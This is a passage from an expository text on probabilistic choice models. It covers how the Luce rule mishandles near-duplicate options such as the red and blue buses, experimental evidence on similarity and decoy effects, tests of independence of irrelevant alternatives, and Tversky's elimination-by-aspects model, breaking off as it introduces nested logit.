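The same error affects how much an observer learns from a single choice. Suppose the observer has two hypotheses about a commuter and thinks them equally likely. Either a bus is worth 3 to the commuter and the car 1, or a bus is worth 1 and the car 3. The menu has one car and n identical buses, and the observer uses the Luce rule and counts every bus separately.

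If the commuter prefers buses, the probability of choosing one particular bus is 3/(3n + 1). If the commuter prefers the car, it is 1/(n + 3). Seeing the commuter board that bus therefore favours the bus hypothesis by the ratio of the two:

3(n + 3) / (3n + 1)

The probability of driving is 1/(3n + 1) for someone who prefers buses and 3/(n + 3) for someone who prefers the car. Seeing the commuter drive therefore favours the car hypothesis by

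3(3n + 1) / (n + 3)

When there is one bus, both ratios are 3. As buses are added they move apart:

| Number of buses | Evidence for "prefers buses" from one bus ride | Updated probability | Evidence for "prefers the car" from one drive | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 0.68 | 4.20 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.56 | 7.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 8.77 | 0.90 |

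If the commuter treats the buses as copies, both ratios should stay at 3. Such a commuter first chooses between car and bus, with probability 3/4 for one and 1/4 for the other, depending on the hypothesis, and then boards one of the n buses at random. The random choice of bus contributes a factor of 1/n under both hypotheses, so it cancels.

With ten buses available, the Luce observer calculates that even a car lover would take some bus on 10 mornings out of 13. A bus ride is therefore not very surprising under either hypothesis, and the observer learns too little from it. The observer treats driving as strong evidence of a preference for the car, because the commuter appears to have turned down ten separate alternatives, but the commuter really turned down only one. Noting the colour of the bus makes no difference, because the likelihood ratio is the same for a particular bus as for "some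 bus".

The two errors do not cancel out over many mornings. Suppose a commuter prefers buses and treats them as copies of one another, and so takes a bus on three mornings out of four. With one bus available, four typical mornings multiply the observer's odds that the commuter prefers buses by 3 × 3 × 3 / 3 = 9. With ten buses, the three rides multiply the odds by about 2 in total and the single drive divides them by 7.15, so the odds fall to 0.28 of what they were. After twenty such mornings, fifteen of them on a bus, the observer gives the correct hypothesis a probability of about 0.2 per cent.

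The observer reaches this conclusion because the Luce rule predicts that, with ten buses available, a bus lover will drive on only 1 morning in 31 and a car lover on 3 in 13, or 23 per cent. The commuter drives on 25 per cent of mornings, which is much closer to the prediction for a car lover. With three buses, the evidence still weakly favours the correct conclusion, but with four it starts to favour the wrong one.

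Copies therefore slow the observer down and also bias the conclusion towards whichever option has the fewest copies. The bias comes from the uneven numbers. It disappears if the menu also has ten identical cars, because every term in the denominator is then multiplied by ten. It also disappears if the observer shows people only one car and one bus at a time.

An observer who watches someone walk across a room usually has to decide which trajectories to list as options. Suppose a table stands in the room with a wide space on its left and a narrow gap on its right. If the observer lists trajectories at a fixed distance from one another, many will pass on the left and few on the right. A person who goes left will then seem to reveal little about their preferences, while a person who goes right will seem to strongly prefer that side. If the observer listed trajectories more densely on the right,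 the same two walks would support different conclusions.

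## Whether people treat similar options as one

The red-bus objection assumes that adding a second bus would not change the number of drivers. Experiments can test this by offering people the same choice with and without a near-copy of one option. In *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) asked what a person who usually chooses a cup of tea over a cup of coffee would do when offered one cup of tea and two cups of coffee.

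Suppose the person took tea 55 per cent of the time when there was one cup of each. If two coffees count as one option, tea keeps its 55 per cent. The Luce rule lowers tea to 38 per cent, which makes coffee the more popular drink. The true figure could also lie anywhere in between, so it is useful to have a measure of where it falls:

degree of substitution = (tea's observed share − tea's Luce share) / (tea's share against one coffee − tea's Luce share)

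The degree of substitution is 0 if the Luce rule is right and 1 if the second coffee takes choices only from the first. If tea's share fell to 46 per cent, the degree of substitution would be about a half.

### The similarity effect

The psychologist Amos Tversky called the pattern in Debreu's example the "similarity effect" in *Elimination by aspects* (1972). *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of several decades of choice experiments, defines the effect as a change in which option is chosen more often. A listener chooses one Beethoven recording over the Debussy more than half the time, but chooses the Debussy more often than either Beethoven when a second recording of the same symphony is added to the menu. This cannot happen under any Luce rule, because an option with a higher value has a higher probability on every menu.

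A change in the order of popularity is good evidence against the Luce rule but weak evidence that people treat the two Beethoven recordings as one. Suppose a listener picks Beethoven over Debussy 55 per cent of the time, and splits evenly between the two Beethovens when both are available. With all three recordings on the menu, the Luce rule predicts a 29 per cent share for Debussy, and full substitution predicts 45 per cent. Debussy becomes the most popular recording once its share passes one third, which is only about 27 per cent of the way from the Luce prediction to full substitution. A listener could therefore show the similarity effect while behaving more like the Luce rule than like someone who treats the two Beethovens as one.

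### Similarity between two options at a time

Similarity also matters when people compare only two options at a time. Many choice rules, including Luce's, give each option one fixed value and let the choice probabilities depend only on those values, a property psychologists call simple scalability. It implies strong stochastic transitivity: if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices.

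Rieskamp and colleagues collected several tests of this condition. Clyde Coombs and Dean Pruitt offered people gambles in 1961 and found violations in 25 per cent of all possible triplets. Betty Griswold and Luce used gambles with cigarettes as prizes the following year and found violations in 26 per cent. Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno asked people in 1971 which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, and 46 per cent of triplets violated the condition.

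These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because chance produces violations too. If people like three celebrities equally, every true probability is one half, but the observed shares will still differ a little from that. A quarter of the time the shares will form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. When they don't, the gap between the top and bottom celebrity has a one-in-three chance of being the largest of the three, as the condition requires. About 75 per cent of such triplets will therefore appear to violate the condition. The size and direction of the violations are better evidence than their number.

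An experiment with gambles by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in 1992 gives both. The three gambles had nearly the same average payoff, about 87 cents:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

People in one experiment judged how strongly they preferred one gamble to another, and Rieskamp and colleagues converted those judgments into shares for their review. People preferred gamble A to B 59 per cent of the time and B to C 72 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to prefer A to C at least 72 per cent of the time, and the Luce rule predicts 79 per cent, but the actual figure was 51 per cent. The result was the same whether or not people played the gambles for money.

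Rieskamp and colleagues explain that people pay more attention to the features on which two options differ. B and C have similar chances of winning, so the difference in prizes stands out and B looks much better than C. A differs from C in both its chance of winning and its prize, which makes the comparison harder and splits people's choices more evenly.

Suppose commuters split evenly between the car and the red bus, and 95 out of 100 prefer a blue bus to the red one because it costs ten cents less. Under the Luce rule, the blue bus is then worth 19 times as much as the red bus, and therefore 19 times as much as the car. The rule thus predicts that lowering the bus fare by ten cents would raise the bus's share against the car from 50 to 95 per cent. This prediction is wrong because the preference for the blue bus was strong only because the two buses were otherwise identical.

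People can also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives when none of the options are alike. In a 1985 experiment, Jerome Busemeyer had people choose between a sure amount and one of two gambles, and paid them according to the outcomes. Both gambles had an average payoff of zero, but the standard deviation was 5 cents for the safer one and 50 cents for the riskier one.

| Certain amount | Chose the safer gamble | Chose the riskier gamble |
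|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 cent | 75% | 56% |
| Gain 1 cent | 30% | 50% |

Under the Luce rule, the first row implies that the safer gamble is worth 2.4 times as much as the riskier one, but the second row implies that it is worth only 0.43 times as much. Busemeyer and James Townsend later proposed that a choice probability depends on the average difference between two options divided by how much that difference varies. In their model, a one-cent difference matters much more when the alternative usually pays within a few cents of zero than when its payoff often varies by 50 cents. Correcting the Luce rule only for duplicate options would not remove the inconsistency between the two rows.

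### Decoys and compromises

The similar options discussed so far draw choices away from each other, but adding an option can also make people more likely to choose the one it resembles. Rieskamp and colleagues give the example of a heavy laptop with a large display (6 pounds, 15 inches) and a light one with a small display (3 pounds, 13 inches). The effect of adding a third laptop depends on how it compares with these two.

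| Third laptop | Effect on the light laptop | Name | Can a random utility model produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pounds, 13 inches, from another maker | Loses more buyers than the heavy one does | Similarity effect | Yes |
| 3.5 pounds, 13 inches | Its share rises | Attraction effect | No |
| 2 pounds, 11 inches | Overtakes the heavy one, because it is now in the middle | Compromise effect | Yes, unless its share rises above what it was with two laptops |

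The laptop in the second row is a decoy. It is heavier than the light laptop and no better in any other way, but it isn't clearly worse than the heavy one, which has a larger display. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) introduced this kind of option in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* to challenge the models of their time, which all assumed regularity, meaning that a new option can never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. They acknowledged that earlier experiments had generally supported regularity, but argued that a decoy can consistently violate both regularity and the idea that a new option mainly takes choices from the options it resembles.

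If adding an option leaves the distribution of the other options' utilities unchanged, random utility models satisfy regularity and so can't reproduce the attraction effect. Some of them can reproduce the similarity effect. Tversky's model of that effect, in which people discard options that lack some desirable feature, is a random utility model, as Kohli and Jedidi (2015) note in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. The econometric models that let the utilities of similar options vary together can also produce the effect.

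Rieskamp and colleagues describe attraction effects as highly robust. Experimenters have found them in choices among gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates, both when the same people saw both menus and when different people did. However, in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, Brendl and colleagues (2023) observe that the effect appears only rarely with images, and that existing explanations apply equally to images and numbers, so they don't account for the difference. They propose that it matters whether people can perceive an attribute as an amount, as they can with length or brightness but not with shape or colour, including the colour of a bus.

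For the commuter, a decoy would be a blue bus that follows the same route as the red one but takes five minutes longer. Suppose adding it changes the shares from 50 per cent car and 50 per cent red bus to 45 per cent car, 53 per cent red bus and 2 per cent blue bus. Merging the buses into one option would predict that the car keeps 50 per cent, while the Luce rule, with the blue bus given a low enough value to explain its 2 per cent, would predict 49 per cent each for the car and the red bus. Both predictions would be wrong because the blue bus makes the red one look better.

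The compromise effect also goes against the similarity effect. Itamar Simonson offered people cameras that were cheap and basic, expensive and good, or in between. People were roughly indifferent when they saw two cameras, but when they saw all three they chose the middle one more often than either extreme. The middle camera is the most similar to the other two, so the similarity effect alone would make it lose the most share. Suppose its share falls from 50 per cent with two cameras to 40 per cent with three. The Luce rule predicts a third, so independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, but regularity holds because the share hasn't gone up.

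Several experiments found that attraction effects grow when people take more time, which doesn't fit well with explanations in which people would choose more consistently if they thought for longer. Busemeyer and Townsend's decision field theory predicts this growth. In the theory, attention moves back and forth between attributes, such as weight and display size, and a preference for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold. Options also suppress one another, more strongly the more alike they are, and a longer decision gives the suppression of a similar but clearly worse option more time to work.

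Theories that explain one of the effects often can't explain another. In the componential context theory of Tversky and Simonson, an option loses more from its disadvantages than it gains from equal advantages, and large disadvantages count disproportionately. This favours the middle camera, which has only small disadvantages. But Rieskamp and colleagues prove that the theory can't produce the similarity effect, and that Tversky's earlier model can't produce the compromise effect.

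Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, base a different model on how some brain regions appear to represent value. They divide every option's value by a number that depends on the menu and then apply the Boltzmann formula, so in effect β changes from menu to menu. If a new option raises β enough, the best option's share goes up, so regularity can fail. However, two options with equal values remain tied on every menu. The model therefore can't explain why a decoy would break a tie between the two laptops. And if any two of the car and two identical buses split choices evenly, the model still gives the car a third of the choices when all three are offered.

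### Testing IIA on choice data

Luce proposed testing his rule directly by estimating the ratio of two options' probabilities from a menu of two and again from a menu of three, then comparing the estimates. He calculated that this would take thousands of observations. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015) explain in *Average choice* that ratios are hard to estimate because a small denominator makes them unstable. If 40 people in 100 choose the car and 2 choose the tram, the ratio is 20. If one more person takes the tram instead of the car, it drops to 13.

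Ahn and colleagues suggest testing averages instead of ratios, because averages are much more stable. Suppose a survey describes each flat by its rent, size and distance from the centre. Under the Luce rule, the average of the flats people choose from two lists combined must lie on the straight line between the averages for each list, because the combined choices are a mixture of the two. The test applies only when the lists don't overlap in their features and the options can be described by numbers.

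Econometricians more often use the test that Hausman and McFadden published in 1984, which works with data from a single menu:

1. Fit the Boltzmann model to everyone's choices, and record the estimated weights on features such as cost and travel time.
2. Remove one option, say the blue bus, together with everyone who chose it.
3. Fit the model again to the remaining people, as if the blue bus had never been on the menu.
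4. Compare the two sets of weights, allowing for sampling error.

For a single weight, the test statistic is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between their variances. Suppose the weight on cost is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.03 in the full data and −0.35 with a standard error of 0.05 in the reduced data. The statistic is 0.0225/0.0016, or about 14. If IIA holds, the statistic should exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the analyst rejects IIA.

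The test removes the blue-bus riders from the sample, so the data don't show what they would have done without their bus. This can hide the error in the red-bus example. If the analyst knows only that 50 people drove, 25 took the red bus and 25 took the blue bus, and fits one value for each option, the fits with and without the blue-bus riders agree perfectly, because the ratio of car to red bus is two to one in both. The fits can differ only when features such as cost vary from person to person.

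The test also performs badly when such features are available. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews simulation studies of this test and several related ones. Tim Fry and Mark Harris found that, in samples of realistic size, the tests did not have the intended false-alarm rate. Simon Cheng and J. Scott Long found that the tests often rejected IIA when the data came from a model that satisfied it, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it when the data violated it. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence for the Boltzmann model.

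Seshadri and Ugander also prove a limit that applies to every possible test of IIA. Because IIA can fail in many ways, even on a single menu, a test that must catch any violation has to cover every menu. The number of observations it needs grows at least with the square root of d, the total size of all the menus, apart from a correction for how the menus overlap. If every subset of n options is a menu, d is n·2^(n−1), so the minimum grows exponentially with n. Going from 20 options to 40 multiplies it by about 860.

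The minimum sample is much smaller when the test covers fewer menus. If it covers only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of options, so going from 20 to 40 options doubles it. The minimum also depends on δ, the distance between the actual choices and the nearest Luce rule, and halving δ quadruples it.

These results concern the worst case, in which the analyst does not know where a violation might be. Someone who suspects that two buses are duplicates can offer one group of people the car and the red bus, offer another group the car and both buses, and compare the share of each group that chooses the car. This is a sound test of that suspicion, but it does not test for violations in the other menus.

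### Full or partial substitution

There is strong evidence that similar options compete with each other more than the Luce rule allows. *Empirical Generalizations in the Modeling of Consumer Choice*, a review of research on how shoppers choose, concludes that a choice rule has to account for how similar the options' attributes are. Rieskamp and colleagues report that models that do this have also worked well on data about transport, occupations and car purchases. They add that violations of IIA are less common when all the options are about equally similar and equally easy to tell apart, though they consider this unusual for consumer choices.

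The evidence that people treat similar options as one is much weaker. As the Beethoven example showed, the similarity effect as usually defined requires only modest substitution, and a model may fit better than the Luce rule even with partial substitution. Small differences in quality also affect choices, since a slightly worse copy may almost never be chosen and may increase the original's share, while a slightly better one may take nearly all of the original's choices. Seshadri and Ugander warn that violations of independence differ in direction and size, so it is hard to predict choices from a large menu using experiments with three options.

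Full substitution is therefore a reasonable assumption for copies that the chooser can't tell apart or doesn't care to. For options that are only similar, researchers have to estimate the degree of substitution from data, which takes more data than refuting the Luce rule. Suppose half of commuters drive when there is one bus. If the car's share falls to 33 per cent when a second bus arrives, as the Luce rule predicts, a study with about 65 people choosing from each menu has an even chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the degree of substitution is 0.75, the share falls to 46 per cent, and the study needs about 1,100 people per menu to have the same chance of distinguishing this from full substitution.

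## Elimination by aspects

A choice rule that allows for partial substitution has to represent what the options have in common. Tversky proposed one in 1972 and called it elimination by aspects. In his model every option is a set of aspects, which are properties that an option either has or lacks, such as being a bus, being blue or costing less than $2. Each aspect has a fixed positive value that reflects how much it matters to the person. The person then chooses from a menu in four steps:

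1. List the aspects that some options on the menu have and others lack.
2. Pick one of these aspects at random, with probability proportional to its value.
3. Drop every option that lacks that aspect.
4. If more than one option is left, repeat the steps with the smaller menu.

A commuter might first consider getting to work by nine and eliminate the bus, then consider cost and eliminate the car, which leaves the train. The commuter never weighs the advantages and disadvantages of any option, so a cheap and comfortable bus can be eliminated at the first step because it arrives at five past nine.

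### The car and the two buses

Suppose the car has an aspect worth 1 that neither bus has, the buses share an aspect worth 1, and each bus has a colour worth 0.1. The four values add up to 2.2.

| Aspect picked first | Probability | Options left | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own | 0.45 | Car | Car |
| The one the buses share | 0.45 | Both buses | Either bus, with equal probability |
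| Red | 0.05 | Red bus | Red bus |
| Blue | 0.05 | Blue bus | Blue bus |

The car's probability is therefore 1/2.2, or 0.45, and each bus has a probability of 0.27. The car's probability against a single bus is 1/2.1, or 0.48, and the two buses tie with each other. A Luce rule can match all three pairwise probabilities exactly, with a value of 1 for the car and 1.1 for each bus, but it then gives the car a probability of 1/3.2, or 0.31, when all three options are available. Adding the second bus lowers the car's probability by about 2 percentage points in Tversky's model and 16 under the Luce rule. The degree of substitution is 0.87.

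The model can also produce choice probabilities anywhere between those of the Luce rule and those of full substitution. Let the car, a bus and a tram each have a total value of 1, and let the bus and the tram share aspects worth s. The car is chosen half the time against either one alone, and with probability 1/(3 − s) against both. This probability is a third if the bus and tram share nothing and a half if they share everything. Setting s to 0.62 reproduces the earlier example in which a new tram reduced the car's share from 50 to 42 per cent, which neither merging the tram with the bus nor listing it separately did.

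Tversky's model also reproduces the change in the order of popularity that no Luce rule allows. Suppose the Debussy is worth 1, the two Beethoven recordings share an aspect worth 1.2, and each has a further aspect of its own worth 0.02. In a choice between the Debussy and one Beethoven recording, the listener picks the Beethoven 55 per cent of the time. When all three are available, the listener picks the Debussy 45 per cent of the time and each Beethoven 28 per cent.

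### The formula

For any option x on a menu M of two or more, the model's choice probability is

P(x from M) = (sum of w(α) · P(x from M_α) over the listed aspects α that x has) / (sum of w(β) over all the listed aspects β)

Here w(α) is the value of aspect α, the listed aspects are those from the first step above, and M_α is the set of options on M that have α. The formula is recursive, because P(x from M_α) comes from applying the same formula to the smaller menu M_α. The recursion ends when x is the only option left, and its probability is then 1.

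For three options, we can write the answer out. Let w_x be the total value of the aspects that only x has, w_xy the total value of those that x and y have and z lacks, and so on, and let K be the sum of all six totals. Then

P(x from x, y, z) = (w_x + w_xy · P(x from x, y) + w_xz · P(x from x, z)) / K

P(x from x, y) = (w_x + w_xz) / (w_x + w_xz + w_y + w_yz)

If no two options share an aspect, w_xy, w_xz and w_yz are all zero and the first line becomes w_x/(w_x + w_y + w_z), which is the Luce rule. The same happens on menus of any size, because the first aspect the person picks leaves exactly one option. Aspects that every option has, such as getting the commuter to work, make no difference because they never eliminate anything.

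In *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice*, Batley and Daly (2006) point out that aspects belonging to the same options act as a single aspect whose value is their sum. An analyst can therefore split "being a bus" into "no need to park" and "time to read", each worth 0.5, without changing any prediction. Batley and Daly also treat options with exactly the same aspects as indistinguishable, because no aspect can eliminate one without the other. If the commuter ignores colour, the two buses count as one option and the car's probability is one half.

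### Why similar options are easier to compare

When only two options are left, the aspects they share drop out:

P(x over y) = (value of the aspects only x has) / (value of the aspects that exactly one of the two has)

Elimination by aspects explains how a ten-cent discount can strongly affect the choice between two buses but barely affect the choice between a bus and a car. Suppose the car is worth 1, the buses share an aspect worth 1, and the blue and red buses have advantages of their own worth 0.095 and 0.005. The commuter then chooses the blue bus over the red one 95 per cent of the time, but over the car only 52 per cent of the time. The Luce rule predicted 95 per cent for the latter choice.

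Frank Restle had proposed this rule for pairs in the early 1960s. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* describe how he extended it to larger menus with a tournament, in which two options compete and the winner meets the next one. The tournament does not solve the red-bus problem. If each of the three opening pairs is equally likely, the car in our example wins 31 per cent of the time, about the same as under the Luce rule, because it often has to beat both buses in turn. In Tversky's model, a commuter drops both buses at once when he or she thinks of an advantage that only the car has.

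Tversky and Edward Russo showed the effect of similarity on comparisons in 1969, when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. The inmates were right 85 per cent of the time when the smaller rectangle had a similar shape, and 67 per cent of the time when it had a very different shape but exactly the same area. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, explain such results with a general model:

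P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y))

Here u is utility, F is an increasing function and d measures how different the two options are. d must behave like a distance, so d(x, z) is never more than d(x, y) + d(y, z). In elimination by aspects, u(x) is the total value of x's aspects, d(x, y) is the total value of the aspects that only one of the two has, and F(t) is 1/2 + t/2. With this F, the inmates' answers imply that the rectangle with the very different shape was about twice as far from the larger one as the similar rectangle was. For pairs, the Boltzmann model is the special case in which F is the logistic function and all distances are equal.

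He and Natenzon proved that pairwise choices fit a model of this kind exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. If people choose x over y and y over z at least half the time, they must choose x over z more often than the smaller of those two shares, unless all three shares are equal. If the first two shares are 60 and 80 per cent, for example, the third must be more than 60 per cent, whereas strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 80 per cent. Female túngara frogs choosing mates by their calls chose call B over A in 63 per cent of trials, A over C in 84 per cent and B over C in 69 per cent, so their choices satisfy the moderate condition but not the strong one.

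The gambles that Mellers and colleagues studied violate even moderate transitivity, because the 51 per cent for A over C is below both the 59 per cent for A over B and the 72 per cent for B over C. No set of aspects can reproduce those three figures. However, the figures came from judgments rather than direct counts of choices, and Mellers and colleagues reported only a few exceptions to moderate transitivity in the wider literature.

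Pairwise choices don't always show that two options share aspects. The car and the two equally good buses above produce the same pairwise shares as three unrelated options worth 1, 1.1 and 1.1. Choices from a menu of all three would distinguish these cases, as would choices between the buses if one were slightly better. He and Natenzon leave open how best to extend their general model beyond pairs.

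### One order of aspects per choice

Tversky thought of the sequence of aspects as the person's state of mind at the moment of choice. Suppose that one morning a commuter would consider "bus" first, then "red", then the aspect only the car has, then "blue". That order determines the choice from any menu of these options. We can turn the order into utilities, as Kohli and Jedidi did, by giving the first aspect a value of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and the fourth 1/16. The red bus then gets 0.75, the blue bus 0.56 and the car 0.13. Choosing the available option with the highest utility gives the same result as eliminating options one aspect at a time.

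Elimination by aspects is therefore a random utility model, so it cannot produce decoy effects. Suppose commuters choose between a car and a red bus, and the city adds a slower red bus that has no aspect the first bus lacks. The slower bus never beats the faster one, whatever order a commuter considers the aspects in, so the model predicts that nobody takes it and that the other shares stay as they were. If the faster bus's share rises from 50 to 53 per cent, the model cannot explain the increase with any values for the aspects.

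In 2015, Kohli and Jedidi worked out what distribution of random errors would produce Tversky's probabilities, which he had not done himself. They gave each aspect a utility equal to the logarithm of its value plus an independent Gumbel error, the same error that produces the Boltzmann model when applied to whole options. If the person drew new errors at every stage, Tversky's formula would follow because each stage would be a Luce choice among the remaining aspects. But within a single decision, an aspect could then be the least important at one stage and the most important at the next, which contradicts Tversky's idea of a settled state of mind.

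They proved that a single draw for each aspect is enough. With Gumbel errors, the probability of a complete ranking is a product of Luce choices: the top aspect from all of them, the second from the rest, and so on. Whether "red" ranks above "blue" is therefore independent of whether "bus" ranks first. In the example, the commuter chooses the red bus through the shared aspect when "bus" ranks first and "red" ranks above "blue". Three of the 24 possible orders meet these conditions, and their probabilities add up to 1/2.2 × 1/2, or 0.23, as in Tversky's formula.

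This result makes the model easier to estimate. An analyst can adapt the methods for multinomial logit to fit it by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. The value of an aspect can also depend on measured features or differ from person to person.

In elimination by aspects, independence of irrelevant alternatives holds for aspects rather than options. The odds of picking "red" before "bus" are the same whatever other aspects are on the list. If "car" and "bus" are worth 1 each, two colours worth 0.1 each have little effect. With a hundred buses in a hundred colours, the colours are worth 10 in total and the car's probability falls to 1/12, or 8 per cent. This is much better than the Luce rule, which gives 1 per cent with the same pairwise shares, but it still implies that painting buses in enough different colours would persuade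 most drivers to take the bus. To avoid this, the analyst has to set the value of colour to zero or treat many shades as one aspect.

### Preference trees

An aspect can belong to any group of options except the whole menu. Ten options form 1,022 such groups, and only the ratios between the aspects' values matter, so the full model has 1,021 free parameters. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, note that with 20 options it has more than a million. To reduce the number of parameters, Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a simpler version, the preference tree, in 1979.

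A preference tree has an option at the tip of each branch, and each segment of a branch is an aspect. An option's aspects are the segments on the path from the root to its tip, so options that split late have more in common. The car and the two buses form such a tree. One segment leads to the car, and another, for buses in general, divides into red and blue.

| Rule for ten options | Free numbers |
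|---|---|
| Luce rule | 9 |
| Preference tree | 17 at most |
| Elimination by aspects, every possible aspect | 1,021 |
| Any probabilities at all on every menu | 4,097 |

Tversky and Sattath proved that elimination by aspects on a tree gives the same probabilities as a procedure that works down from the root. At each fork, the person takes a branch with probability proportional to the total value of everything on it. In the example, the car's branch is worth 1 and the bus branch is worth 1 + 0.1 + 0.1, so the person again chooses the car with probability 1/2.2.

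The two procedures describe different ways of thinking. Someone working down the tree must choose the bus before considering its colour, while someone eliminating by aspects may start by ruling out everything that isn't red. Tversky and Sattath expected people to work down a tree when a decision has a natural order, such as picking between train and plane before looking at timetables, and to eliminate more freely when choosing a restaurant or a film. Because both procedures give the same choice frequencies, finding out which one a person used takes another kind of experiment, as Batley and Daly observe in a similar case.

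Trees have a testable consequence when two of three options share a branch. The direct odds between those two must be at least as extreme as the odds calculated from each one's odds against the third option. With the discounted blue bus above, the direct odds of blue against red are 19 to 1, while the odds calculated through the car are only 1.09 to 1. The Luce rule requires the two figures to be equal, so direct odds closer to even than the indirect odds would count against both trees and the Luce rule.

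A tree can't represent aspects that cut across each other. If the menu has a red car, a blue car, a red bus and a blue bus, a tree can include an aspect shared by only the two cars or one shared by only the two red vehicles, but not both.

Kohli and Jedidi compared a tree with a multinomial logit model and a nested logit model, an econometric model that also groups similar options. They used data from 210 people travelling between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne by car, train, bus or plane. Without information on cost and time, the tree and the nested logit model fitted equally well, as expected, because the paper proves that they are equivalent in that case. With travel costs, times and details of the travellers included, the tree correctly predicted 82 per cent of the choices held back for testing, against 73 per cent for multinomial logit and 70 per cent for nested logit.

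That is a sizable advantage, but the sample was small, and the tree was the best-fitting of several tried. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of how the models handle similar options, because the tree did better than nested logit only when features such as cost entered the two models in different ways.

### Gathering evidence over time

Sequential-sampling models, such as decision field theory (described earlier), explain the similarity effect without assuming that people eliminate options. In these models, a person accumulates evidence for each option until the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold.

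Suppose the commuter's attention alternates between speed, which favours the car, and cost, which favours both buses. When the commuter happens to think more about cost, they prefer both buses to the car and choose one of them. When they think more about speed, they choose the car. They therefore take the car about half the time, although there are two buses.

The strength of the effect depends on how closely the evidence for the two buses is correlated. In a simplified version, the commuter decides at a fixed time, the evidence for each option is normally distributed with the same average and spread, and the car's evidence is independent of the buses'. If the evidence for the two buses is uncorrelated, the commuter chooses the car a third of the time. If the correlation is 0.9, the commuter chooses the car 45 per cent of the time, the same share as in Tversky's model.

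In both accounts, therefore, adding a copy of the bus does little to reduce the car's chance of being chosen, because the thoughts that favour one bus also favour the other. In decision field theory, options also suppress one another, so the model can produce the decoy effects that elimination by aspects rules out. However, it is more complicated and usually has no simple formula for the choice probabilities.

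### Deciding what the aspects are

Kohli and Jedidi (2015) reported that elimination by aspects had seen little practical use in the four decades since Tversky proposed it. Gensch and Ghose (1997), in *Improving PRETREE's predictive capabilities*, wrote that hierarchical models in general were used much less than logit, despite much evidence that they come closer to how individuals choose. Kohli and Jedidi suggest that elimination by aspects discouraged researchers because it lacked an error theory and was distant from utility maximization. Their own theory addresses both, so the model should become more popular if those were the main obstacles.

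I suspect the larger obstacle is the list of aspects. McFadden, who thought the model had considerable potential for econometrics, complained in 1981 that it offers little guidance on how the value of an aspect should depend on things the analyst can measure. Continuous quantities are especially awkward, because an option either has an aspect or lacks it. With a cut-off of $2, fares of $1.99 and $2.01 differ as much as fares of $1 and $10. Kohli and Jedidi had a similar problem with their travel data. A $120 air ticket may be cheap between Sydney and Canberra but expensive between Sydney and Melbourne, and the data didn't record which cities people were travelling between. They therefore couldn't use price as an aspect, and let it adjust the value of each option instead.

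An analyst can also try to infer the aspects from the choices by giving every possible group of options its own aspect and keeping those that improve the model's fit. Kohli and Jedidi cite a study that did this with households' choices among five brands, which form only 30 groups. They consider the approach practical only when there are few options, and the analyst still has to work out what the brands in each group have in common.

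It may be impossible to tell from people's choices how much two options have in common. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 commuters drive and 25 take each bus. If the car has a value of 2, the buses' shared aspect a value of s and each colour a value of 1 − s/2, every s from 0 to 2 reproduces these shares exactly. If the blue bus disappears, the model predicts that 67 per cent will drive when s is 0 and 50 per cent when s is 2. The analyst's assumption about how much the buses have in common therefore determines the forecast. Kohli and Jedidi recommend keeping the same pairs of options on several menus and changing what else is available.

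With only three options, even data from every menu provide a weak test. The full model has five free numbers, and the choice probabilities on the four menus of two or more options also have five, so the model can fail only by breaking an inequality. Batley and Daly list three inequalities that an analyst can check without estimating any values. Two are regularity and moderate transitivity. The third is that the probability of choosing x from three options must be at least the product of its probabilities against each of the other two. So if the car ties with each bus, its share when both buses are available must be from 25 to 50 per cent. The Luce rule's 33 per cent and full substitution's 50 per cent both fall within this range.

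## Nested logit and the generalized-extreme-value family

Elimination by aspects represents similarity by listing what options have in common. Econometricians mostly represent it through the error that a random utility model adds to V, the systematic part of each option's utility. The error stands for everything the analyst hasn't measured, such as how crowded the bus is or how the commuter feels that morning about sitting next to strangers. Multinomial logit treats these errors as independent, which is hard to believe of a red bus and a blue bus. Their errors should be almost equal, because a commuter who doesn't want to ride one won't want to ride the other either.

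When the errors for the red and blue buses are strongly correlated, adding the blue bus barely changes the probability of driving. On mornings when the car has a higher utility than the red bus, it usually has a higher utility than the blue bus too, so the commuter usually drives whether there is one bus or two.

The probit model uses normal errors and allows any pattern of correlations among them. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire explain in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions* that it has had very few applications because its probabilities have no simple formula, the calculation soon becomes intractable as the menu grows, and the number of unknown correlations rises with the square of the number of options. Nested logit, which Moshe Ben-Akiva first proposed in 1973, allows fewer patterns of correlation but has a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

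### Choosing a nest and then an option

The analyst first sorts the options into groups called nests, here one nest for the car and another for the two buses. Each bus then has an error of its own and a second error that it shares with the other bus. With β set to 1, the probability of an option is the chance of choosing its nest multiplied by the chance of choosing it within the nest:

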